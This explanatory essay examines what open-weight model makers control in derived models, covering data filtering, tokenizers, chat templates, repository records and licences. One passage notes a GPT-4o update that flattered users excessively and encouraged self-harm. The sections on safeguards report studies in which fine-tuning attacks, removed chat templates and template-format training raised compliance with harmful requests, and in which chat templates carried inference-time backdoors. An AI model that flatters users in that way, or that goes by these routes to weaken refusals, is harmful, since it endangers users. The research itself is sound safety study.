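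The results of fine-tuning on harmless data may matter more for ordinary derivatives. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, as a company might train a model on its own documents. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from it. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts how an already trained model processes harmful text, quickly stopped working. A company could therefore remove that safeguard by accident.

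Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The multiple-choice questions measure knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out. The fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, which is a lot for such a test but only about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining, and it took about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and that developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

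Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of trait. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it can durably remove knowledge of an entire scientific field, but not simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to refuse harmful requests. They also cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. An originator may therefore be able to keep a derivative ignorant of virology, but has no comparable way to prevent it from using toxic language.

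### Does inheritance amount to control?

A derived model can inherit traits its developer didn't ask for, such as DeepSeek's censorship, a student model's preference for wolves, or a filtered model's lack of biology knowledge. In that sense the original developer has influenced the derived model, but whether this counts as control depends partly on whether the original developer intended it.

O'Brien and colleagues chose what their models would not know, and that choice withstood attempts to reverse it. This is the best case for treating inheritance as control. Censorship is a weaker case. DeepSeek and Alibaba trained it in deliberately, but two of the four Japanese models lost it without, as far as anyone knows, any special effort by their makers. Alibaba could hardly have predicted which two. Hidden preferences do not support treating inheritance as control at all, because an originator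 can't steer anyone with a trait it doesn't know about. Such a trait may still cause a defect in someone else's product, which raises a separate question of liability.

Once the weights are released, the originator cannot change even the traits it chose in copies that others hold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Similarly, if China relaxed its rules, DeepSeek could change how its own service answers questions about Taiwan, but copies of R1 would keep giving the old answer until someone retrained them. Perplexity, which did not make R1, has already had more influence over some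 of those copies than DeepSeek has.

A developer that releases open weights can still change what later derivatives inherit if their makers build on its next model. The Japanese company rinna built its Nekomata models on Alibaba's first Qwen in December 2023, then released a new series based on Qwen2.5 in February 2025. This gave Alibaba a second chance to shape what rinna's customers would get, although one of the new models also drew on DeepSeek's R1.

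## Tokenizers and chat templates: tests of the parts shipped with the weights

A company that builds on Qwen, as rinna did, gets Qwen's tokenizer and chat template along with the weights. Both are small files that anyone can edit. According to economic theory, fine-tuners will mostly leave them alone, because the weights work best with the text format that Alibaba used in training. Researchers have tested the effects of changing them. Replacing a tokenizer takes extra work and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Editing a template takes minutes, but can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

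### Building a vocabulary

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary, which lists every token it can produce, and a rule for cutting text into those tokens. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of writing and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this, treating each new token as one unit, until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. In English, the program might join "t" and "h" early on, then "th" and "e", so that "the" soon becomes a single token, while rare words stay in several pieces.

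OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a byte-pair vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. This vocabulary adds tokens for the chat format to the one OpenAI built for hosted models such as GPT-4o.

The model receives only each token's number, which it uses to look up that token's row of learned values in its input table. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 values per row, the table has about 524 million parameters. Many models have a second table of the same size for output, which they use to score every token when choosing the next one. In gpt-oss, where each row has 2,880 values, the two tables together hold about 1.16 billion parameters. That is 1% of the larger model and more than 5% of the smaller one.

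The tables work only with the vocabulary the developer used in training. Suppose number 5,000 stands for "river" in one vocabulary and "tax" in another. A model trained with the first vocabulary but given the second tokenizer will look up "river" whenever a text contains "tax". Anyone who wants a different vocabulary therefore has to rebuild the tables.

### One greeting in several languages

Languages that are rare in the sample of writing end up in many short pieces. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company counted the tokens in a short greeting in 20 languages, first with its older tokenizer and then with the newer one that gpt-oss extends. These are some of the counts:

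| Language | Older tokenizer | Newer tokenizer |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

The greeting took almost six times as many tokens in Telugu as in English with the older tokenizer, and takes a little less than twice as many with the newer one. Hosting companies usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so Telugu speakers pay more and can fit less text into a conversation.

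OpenAI chose these examples to present its new tokenizer. Microsoft's comparison of Indian languages had more mixed results. The average count for Malayalam fell from 4,775 tokens to 957, but the count for Manipuri didn't improve. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss for Manipuri speakers can teach it to write better Manipuri, but each sentence will still take as many tokens as before, because OpenAI chose the tokenizer before it trained the model.

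### Replacing the tokenizer

In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2. They first built new input and output tables, copying Llama's rows for tokens that were in both vocabularies. They split each token that was only in Qwen2's vocabulary into pieces that Llama already had, and averaged the rows of those pieces. For example, a new token for "sunflower" might start as the average of the rows for "sun" and "flower".

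They then trained the altered model on a general collection of instructions and answers, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with four methods that also made the model imitate the original Llama's predictions. Three of the four came from earlier research and are abbreviated below. The scores are for general knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval) and exam questions in Chinese (AGIEval).

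| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Knowledge | Instructions | Chinese exams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original tokenizer | 60.5 | 66.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2 tokenizer, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.1 | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2 tokenizer, DSKD | 50.5 | 28.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2 tokenizer, MinED | 58.2 | 62.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2 tokenizer, ALM plus fine-tuning | 58.9 | 58.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2 tokenizer, new byte-level method | 58.3 | 30.6 | 36.0 |

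Most methods preserved the model's general knowledge, but three of the five cut its ability to follow instructions by more than half. This fits the evidence that what a model learns in post-training is easier to disturb than what it learns in pretraining. Every method also lowered the model's scores on the Chinese exams by about seven points or more, even though the new tokenizer came from a Chinese company.

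Singh and colleagues also converted the model to read single bytes, which would free it from any developer's vocabulary. Its knowledge score fell to about 39, whichever method they used. But they trained only an adapter, and they say that training all the weights might work better. *Bolmo* (2025) reports a much better conversion to bytes. Its developers designed a new architecture and first trained the converted model to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. The converted model came close to the best models with ordinary tokenizers. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), which introduced the ALM method, also reports moving models from one ordinary tokenizer to another with little loss.

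The amount of extra training varies just as widely. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites one study in which replacing a tokenizer took extensive further pretraining, and another in which larger additions to the vocabulary needed longer training. The method in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) takes less compute because it freezes the rest of the model and mainly trains the input rows of the new tokens. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) avoids training by calculating each new row as a weighted combination of existing ones.

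People who replace an originator's tokenizer still benefit from the originator's embedding table. *BuzzASR* (2026) describes speech recognition models for single languages, each with a new tokenizer, and compares three approaches in 17 languages. The median error rate was 7.4 per 100 characters when the new rows were built from the old ones, 15.1 when the new rows started out random, and 15.7 when the old vocabulary was kept and the new tokens were added to the end.

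So a determined team can replace a tokenizer, and the work is getting easier, but most teams don't try. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls reuse a reasonable default for developers who care about compatibility and engineering time, but warns that few of them test or document whether the old tokenizer suits their language or field.

### Merging, drafting and distilling

Compatibility matters because several useful techniques rely on two models sharing a vocabulary. The simplest, merging, averages the models' embedding tables row by row, so each row must stand for the same token in both. If row 5,000 stands for "river" in one model and "tax" in the other, the average represents neither token. Tables of different lengths can't be averaged without further work.

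Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft a few tokens at a time. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token, and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. If the two models have different vocabularies, the software has to convert each draft to text and retokenize it before the check, and the tokens may not line up. A team that fine-tunes a large model can avoid this by drafting with a small model from the same family, provided that the two share a tokenizer and the team doesn't change it. This favours originators that publish models in several sizes.

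Distillation depends less on a shared vocabulary, because the student can learn from the teacher's written answers. DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models this way on R1's output. The vocabulary matters more when the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, since, as Singh and colleagues point out, a list of 50,000 probabilities can't be compared directly with a list of 32,000.

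Singh and colleagues measured how much a model gains by learning from a teacher model's probabilities as well as from worked solutions. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to teach mathematics to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On school-level problems, Gemma scored 59.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 62.6% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities through their method. The teacher scored 87.3%. On harder problems, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. Choosing an unusual tokenizer therefore does little to help an originator keep rivals from copying its model's skills.

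### What a chat template adds

A language model continues a single stretch of text. To make it converse, developers train it on text in which special markers show where each message starts and who wrote it. A chat template inserts these markers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as an executable program, usually written in a language called Jinja2, that runs each time someone sends the model a message. The program can contain conditions and loops, so it can do much more than insert markers.

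OpenAI calls its format for gpt-oss "harmony". In the model card's example, an application supplies an instruction ("Use a friendly tone"), a description of a weather lookup function, and a user's question ("What is the weather like in SF?"). Once these are formatted, the model receives the following parts in order, with markers between the messages.

| Part of the formatted text | Where it comes from |
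|---|---|
| A sentence identifying the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI | Harmony's default |
| The model's knowledge cutoff and the current date | Harmony's default, with the date filled in |
| The reasoning level, here "low" | The application's choice |
| The three channels the model may write in, and which one to use for function calls | Harmony's rules |
| The instruction to be friendly | The application |
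| The weather function and the inputs it accepts | The application, in harmony's notation |
| The question about San Francisco | The user |
| A marker that opens the model's reply | Harmony's rules |

The user typed seven words, and the opening system message added about 40. Most users would never see them.

The markers also determine whose instructions take priority. Harmony has five roles, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicts between them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The developer is whoever builds the application. The *Chat Template Description* in the documentation for XTuner, an independent training toolkit, explains this role separately because conventional templates have only system, user and assistant.

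The three channels separate text for different readers. The model writes its reasoning in "analysis", calls functions in "commentary" and answers the user in "final". In the weather example, it first reasons that it needs the function. It then writes a message to the function in the commentary channel, giving San Francisco as the location. The message ends with a marker that should make the software stop generating text and run the function. When the conversation continues after a final answer, the software should remove the earlier reasoning.

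OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason longer when a few words of text in the system message set the reasoning level to "high" rather than "low". On the AIME 2025 competition mathematics problems, the larger model got 50.4% right at the low setting and 92.5% at the high one, without tools. Whoever sets the default level therefore strongly affects how capable the model seems and how long people wait for an answer.

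A default system prompt can also remain in place after another company adapts the model. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user's formatted conversation opened with "You are ChatGPT", though the user hadn't written that line. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss and sells it under another name has to replace that sentence, or its product may identify itself as ChatGPT. A default prompt can also affect less obvious behaviour, as Qwen's did in the subliminal learning experiments.

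### Getting the format right

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the harmony format. It adds that people who run the model through Hugging Face, Ollama or vLLM needn't worry about this, because that software applies the format for them. These users therefore depend on the software's developers to have implemented the format correctly.

Soon after OpenAI released the weights in August 2025, a user compared the chat template in OpenAI's Hugging Face repository with OpenAI's written guide and found several differences. For example, the guide lets the model tell the user what it is about to do before it calls a function, but the template put any such message in the model's private reasoning. A maintainer of the template replied that they had followed the output of OpenAI's harmony software instead of the guide because much was still "in flux" during development. When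 another user pointed out a different mismatch, an OpenAI employee answered that the guide was wrong and corrected it.

The first user also found that a settings file left the marker that ends a function call off its list of stop signals, so the model kept writing past it and, in the user's words, "kind of goes off the rails". Someone who downloaded the official files and asked about the weather could get a broken answer even though the weights were fine.

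### Refusals without the usual format

A wrong format can also make a model less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on harmful requests, with and without their chat templates. The table shows the percentage of requests in one test set, HarmBench, that each model complied with. Nobody had retrained these models since their developers released them.

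| Model | With its chat template | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 33.9 |

Llama complied almost three times as often when the conversation markers were missing. Budathoki and colleagues also removed the markers a few at a time, but no single kind of marker explained the results across all three models.

Refusals probably depend partly on the chat template because developers train the model to refuse in conversations that use it. If so, the originator's safety training works best for people who keep its defaults. Someone who writes their own software to run the model and formats messages carelessly could accidentally weaken the refusals.

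### Training in the chat format

Budathoki and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when people train a model further. They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into the three small ones, using about 15,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They did this once with each family's chat template and once with plain text, and kept everything else the same. They then tested all the students with the chat template, as most users would run them.

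| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The figures are again percentages of harmful requests that the model complied with. Each row shows the test on which that model's rate rose most. On the other test, the students distilled with the template complied with 3.5 to 6.1 percentage points more requests than those distilled on plain text. The effect also occurs without distillation, as ordinary fine-tuning with the template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench by 37 points, slightly more than distillation did.

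Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the template's markers are closely linked to the model's refusals, so training on thousands of helpful answers in the same format weakens the link. Their measurements inside the models support this. They found the pattern of activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each student model before distillation, and compared it with the same pattern afterward. A similarity of 1 would mean that the pattern's direction had not changed. For Gemma, the similarity was 0.99 after training on plain text and 0.53 after training with the template.

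Their SORRY-Bench results point the same way. The students distilled on plain text kept nearly all their refusals when tested with the template, but without it their compliance rate was 13 to 21 percentage points higher than the original models'. Distillation seems to have weakened refusals mainly in the plain-text format used in training.

Budathoki and colleagues' claim that the student's format matters more than the teacher's is less secure. When only the student used the chat template, Llama complied with 13.4% of HarmBench requests, far fewer than the 29.8% when neither model used it. Perhaps a student learns less of anything, good or bad, from a teacher that reads the text in a different format. They also used small students, trained only adapters, and had other AI models judge the answers.

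Fine-tuners still have a good reason to use the template. Training with it raised Gemma's score for matching reference answers from 22.4 to 30.2, while training on plain text raised it only to 23.6. An equal mix of the two formats gave nearly all of the template's improvement, but still more than doubled Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench. If an originator persuades everyone to adopt its format, its models' refusals may therefore weaken faster, because people will fine-tune in the same format the originator used to teach those refusals.

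### Safety instructions in the template

A template can also strengthen refusals. Its text comes before the user's message, in the place for system instructions, which developers train models to prioritize. To test whether this position could make models safer, Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that labels the user's input as untrusted and removes any role markers from it, so that a user can't pass off a message as a system instruction.

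Fogel and colleagues tested a safety-oriented template on seven models from different families, using 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts. On average, the models refused about 61% of the malicious prompts by default, 67% with a safety-oriented system prompt, 69% with the template, and 73% with both. Fogel and colleagues give the average gain from using both as 12.5%. The models refused almost none of the harmless prompts.

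The benefit varied a lot. Adding the template alone did not change the refusal rate of Mistral's model, which stayed at 29% of malicious prompts. Llama refused more often with either measure alone than with both together. With only 100 malicious prompts per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

An originator could ship such a template with its weights, and people who changed nothing would get the extra protection. But anyone can delete it in a text editor, which is far easier than training refusals away. Third parties can also alter templates in ways that harm the people who use them.

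### Who decides which template people run

Volunteers such as bartowski make most of their smaller files in a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, tokenizer and template together. Whoever makes a GGUF file therefore chooses the template inside it.

Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, or about one for every 57 repositories. So most people who repackage models evidently reuse someone else's template. But 3,130 is far more than the number of well-known model families. Some of the variety comes from the original developers releasing new versions, and some templates may differ by only a few characters. The count doesn't measure how many of the changes affect behaviour, or how many people use each template.

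Packing everything into one file also slows down corrections. If Qwen fixes an error in its template, a GGUF file that a volunteer made earlier still contains the error. To get the fix, the user has to either download a new file after the volunteer rebuilds it or tell the serving software to use another template. Many users won't know about the error.

People can read a template, but not weights. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. A difference isn't necessarily a problem, because companies often add their own instructions or safety rules, and volunteers sometimes fix bugs before the originator does.

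The originator has the strongest influence at the start, because it trains the model on one format and writes or approves the first template. Anyone who strays far from that format risks worse answers and weaker refusals. But a volunteer who packages the model and stays close to that format can change its default instructions, reasoning level or safety rules for everyone who downloads the file, without the originator's permission.

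## Repository records: who builds on whom, and who keeps to the licence

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing derivatives, hosted more than 2.5 million models by February 2026, and many model pages name the model from which theirs was derived. Researchers have used these records to trace families of models, count downloads, and compare a derivative's licence with its parent's. The records are good evidence of whose models people choose to build on, but they provide much less evidence of how derivatives behave or what companies do with models in private.

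### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models. Anyone who uploads a model can tag it with its parent and mark it as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge. The researchers joined these tags into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Of these, 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes.

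Many model family trees are wide and shallow, though a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. The ten largest trees grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. A developer that wants people to keep building on its models therefore probably has to keep releasing new ones.

Laufer and colleagues also scored how similar models' tags were, giving more weight to rare terms. The tags list details such as licence, languages, task and software library. Models from the same tree were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of one parent were more alike than either was to the parent. If tags changed at random, each fine-tune would be more like the parent than like the other fine-tune, so fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same changes. For instance, many drop most of the parent's languages and keep English.

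Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models and didn't run the models, so their results don't show that derivatives soon stop behaving like the original. Some of the similarity in the descriptions may also come from shared software. About 30% of derivatives have documentation marked as automatically generated, and the programs that generated it may also fill in tags.

### Do derivatives replace their parents?

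A popular fine-tune can become the model that other people build on, which would weaken the originator's position. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, measured how often this happens, using 2,556,240 records collected on 3 February 2026. They took each model that had both a parent and derivatives of its own, and looked at what people published in the 90 days after its release. They counted new models built on it but not on its parent (X), on both (Y), and on the parent but not on it (Z). Their index is

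(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The score runs from −1, when everyone stays with the parent, to 1, when everyone moves to the new model. With three models in the first group, one in the second and two in the third, it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The average score across 29,286 models was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. The trend line reached zero only for models with about 149 derivatives. People mostly build on the parent model directly instead of on somebody else's modification of it.

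The index exaggerates this somewhat. A fine-tune that attracts 20 derivatives in 90 days, which is a lot, still scores −0.92 if the popular Qwen model it was built on attracts 500 others. A high score doesn't always mean an outsider has taken over, either. Hugging Face lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but Alibaba made both.

Wei and colleagues also had to leave out base models, which have no parent, so their index can't detect people switching from one family to another, such as from Llama to Qwen. Switching is the greater threat to an originator, because people who switch no longer inherit the originator's pretraining, as they still do when they build on an outsider's fine-tune.

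### Who gets the downloads

Download histories are better evidence of such moves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* draws on Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For most comparisons they counted only downloads in a model's first year, because automated programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. The developers of vLLM, for example, test their software with a small Meta model from 2022, and each test can add a download.

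Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply, first as hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and later as DeepSeek and Qwen became popular. The researchers tracked concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.25 for four equal developers and 1 for a monopoly. The index fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025.

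These were some of the most downloaded uploaders of models created between August 2024 and August 2025:

| Uploader | Share of downloads | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Repackaging other developers' models |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | Training its own models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Repackaging other developers' models |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Training its own models |
| mlx-community | 2.6% | Repackaging other developers' models |

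One group of repackagers had more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. The table credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, but much of what the repackagers upload comes from developers like these two. The researchers therefore also made a count that credits the developer of the base model, which better shows whose training people are using. The table is still more useful for seeing who chose the quantization and the chat template, which for a large share of users was someone other than the original developer.

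Over the same year, China's share of downloads passed that of the United States for the first time, at 17.1% to 15.8%. But the researchers assigned no country to individuals or international online groups, which accounted for more than half of the downloads, so the national comparison covers only the rest.

The rise of DeepSeek and Qwen fits the prediction that developers will switch model families when a rival is sufficiently better. Their rise took only a year or two, far less time than a phone maker would need to replace Android.

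### The leading families in 2026

Chinese developers still led in 2026, at least on benchmarks. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's newest model had overtaken models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 4 November, and Franzen expected the model to become the world's strongest open-weight model when it did.

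The strongest model isn't necessarily the one most people build on. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, more than 7,000 times as many, and few people can fine-tune a model that large. Alibaba probably gains more influence over derivatives by regularly publishing small models than Moonshot does by ranking first on a benchmark.

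The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models had spread across the American economy, but that much of their use was hard to track.

### What the records miss

Repository records can miss heavy use of a model, as Airbnb's case shows. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb also said it had not paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. Such a model can appear in Hugging Face's logs as a single download, or as none if Airbnb got the weights elsewhere. Alibaba may have known no more about Airbnb's use than the public did. Smalley's *US companies’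 use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) explains that the committees found out by asking, and that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, all briefed them.

Public derivatives can be hard to trace too. Wei and colleagues found usable information about parentage for about 750,000 models, or 29% of their records. Some of the others are original models, and some are surely derivatives whose makers didn't fill in the parent model field. The tags also omit links between releases from the same developer, such as Qwen2 and Qwen3, and Laufer and colleagues had to treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families. Researchers can sometimes identify an undeclared parent from the weights or outputs, which matters when assigning responsibility for harm.

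None of the three studies tested what the models do. A fine-tune without refusals and one that still refuses can have identical tags.

### What the licences ask for

An originator can use a model's licence to set conditions even for users it will never hear of. The MIT and Apache licences require very little. Someone who passes on an MIT-licensed model has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache also requires people to mark the files they have changed, and it ends a user's patent licence if the user sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Neither licence restricts what people use the model for.

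Meta's Llama licences impose more conditions. Under the version for Llama 3.3, a company needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Only a handful of companies had that many, and those that passed the limit later did not need permission. Anyone who distributes a product or service containing the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes a model trained from Llama or its outputs must give it a name beginning with "Llama". Users must also follow an acceptable use policy, which bans military uses among others.

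Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds one condition to the MIT terms. A commercial product built on the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The condition set off an argument about whether the model still counted as open source, which Stef's *A new kind of badgeware license?* brought to a mailing list on open-source licensing.

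The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository requires some companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. This applies if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", not open source.

| Licence | What large companies must do | Naming rule | Limits on use |
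|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache | Nothing extra | None beyond keeping notices | None |
| Llama 3.3 | Get permission above 700 million monthly users | "Built with Llama"; derivatives' names begin with "Llama" | Acceptable use policy |
| Kimi K2 | Follow the naming rule | "Kimi K2" on large commercial products | None |
| Kimi K3 | Sign an agreement if they host models and exceed $20 million a year | "Kimi K3" on large commercial products | Obey applicable law |

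Moonshot's revenue threshold for hosting companies is far lower than it looks next to the one in the naming rule, because it applies to annual rather than monthly revenue and counts everything the company sells. A cloud company that earns $25 million a year from other services and $10,000 from Kimi K3 still needs an agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every platform reselling models exceeds it.

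Moonshot appears to have gained control over hosting this way. On the day it published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. A large host must reach an agreement with Moonshot before offering K3, whereas an Apache licence would let any host undercut Moonshot. The matching prices don't prove that Moonshot set them, because the model is expensive to run and the hosts may have copied the going rate.

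Contracts with hosts can also bind customers more tightly than the licence does. Databricks' terms forbid customers to use Kimi models, derivatives or outputs to build anything that competes with Kimi. K3's licence has no such ban, so people who download the weights directly don't face this restriction.

Acceptable use policies cover only a small share of model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, in a sample of the most downloaded models, those with such a policy accounted for 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Models under open-use licences accounted for 55.1%, and models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2%.

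### Derivatives with looser licences than their parents

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence tags of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The tags differed in about 15% of pairs (some 48,000). To find out whether the changes had a direction, they arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes. That order matched 84% of them, whereas no order would match much more than half if people had switched at random.

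Licences with restrictions, including those for Gemma and several versions of Llama, mostly came first in the ordering, while Apache and a group of Creative Commons licences came later. So derivatives tend to have looser terms than their parents. Exceptions include the Llama 3.3 licence and one Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use, which both came after MIT.

The clearest problem is with Gemma. Google's licence required anyone who passed on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which restricted uses such as sexual chatbots. Uploaders who changed the Gemma licence tag most often replaced it with Apache or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

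A changed tag isn't always a breach. The Apache licence allows people to put their own changes under different terms, and somebody might tag an adapter "MIT" for only the part they made, while including Google's agreement as a separate file. An unchanged tag doesn't prove compliance either, since an uploader can keep the Llama tag and ignore the use policy. Still, the figures suggest that tens of thousands of uploaders either didn't know the parent model's terms or weren't worried about enforcement. Laufer and colleagues favour the second explanation, but ignorance seems at least as likely for hobbyists, who often copy their settings from a tutorial.

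Large developers depart from licence terms too. DeepSeek called one of its distilled models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence says the name should begin with "Llama". DeepSeek did acknowledge the Llama licence on the model's page, and Meta made no public objection.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over an open-weight licence began on 19 March 2026, when Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning in the announcement that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor had continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of data, mostly code, then trained it on realistic programming tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for the previous version.

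Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) credits a developer, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says Moonshot's employees investigated the model. Both may be right, if the employees followed up the developer's discovery. The blog WhyOps suggests that an internal model name revealed the connection. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger soon called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

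K2.5's licence had the same thresholds as K2's, with "Kimi K2.5" as the name to display, according to a comment quoting it in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. WhyOps puts Cursor's revenue at roughly $160 million a month, about eight times the threshold. On those terms alone, Cursor should have displayed the name prominently in its product.

But Cursor may not have been relying on those terms. Moonshot publicly congratulated it the day after the launch, and their partnership through Fireworks AI may have waived the naming rule, though the contract's terms aren't public. Moonshot's licence for K3, released four months later, explicitly exempts people who use the model through a certified hosting partner from the naming rule. Moonshot hasn't said whether Cursor's case prompted the exemption.

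Moonshot had good reasons not to complain, since Cursor was a prominent customer and the episode advertised Kimi as a base for commercial products. Mostly outsiders objected, and their criticism got Cursor to name its source. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that Cursor chose it for how well it did on tests of coding knowledge, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it ran.

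The team also tried its training method on a smaller Qwen model, so it had experience with another model family. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reported in November that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, so Moonshot may soon lose Cursor for reasons unrelated to licences.

### Can an originator enforce its licence?

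No open-weight developer is publicly known to have sued the maker of a derived model for breaking its licence, or to have announced that it had terminated a licence. Private letters and settlements may exist, but they would do little to deter others who don't know about them.

Some licences let the originator terminate them. One from the Chinese developer MiniMax, published on Hugging Face, lets the company end the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. Moonshot's K3 licence has no termination clause. Even if it had one, Moonshot would struggle to detect a breach by a company that runs a derivative on its own servers, as Airbnb does.

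It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights. A licence normally works by permitting copying that copyright would otherwise forbid. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. That case was about a picture, not a model, but an automated training process produced Qwen's weights, without anyone at Alibaba choosing the individual numbers.

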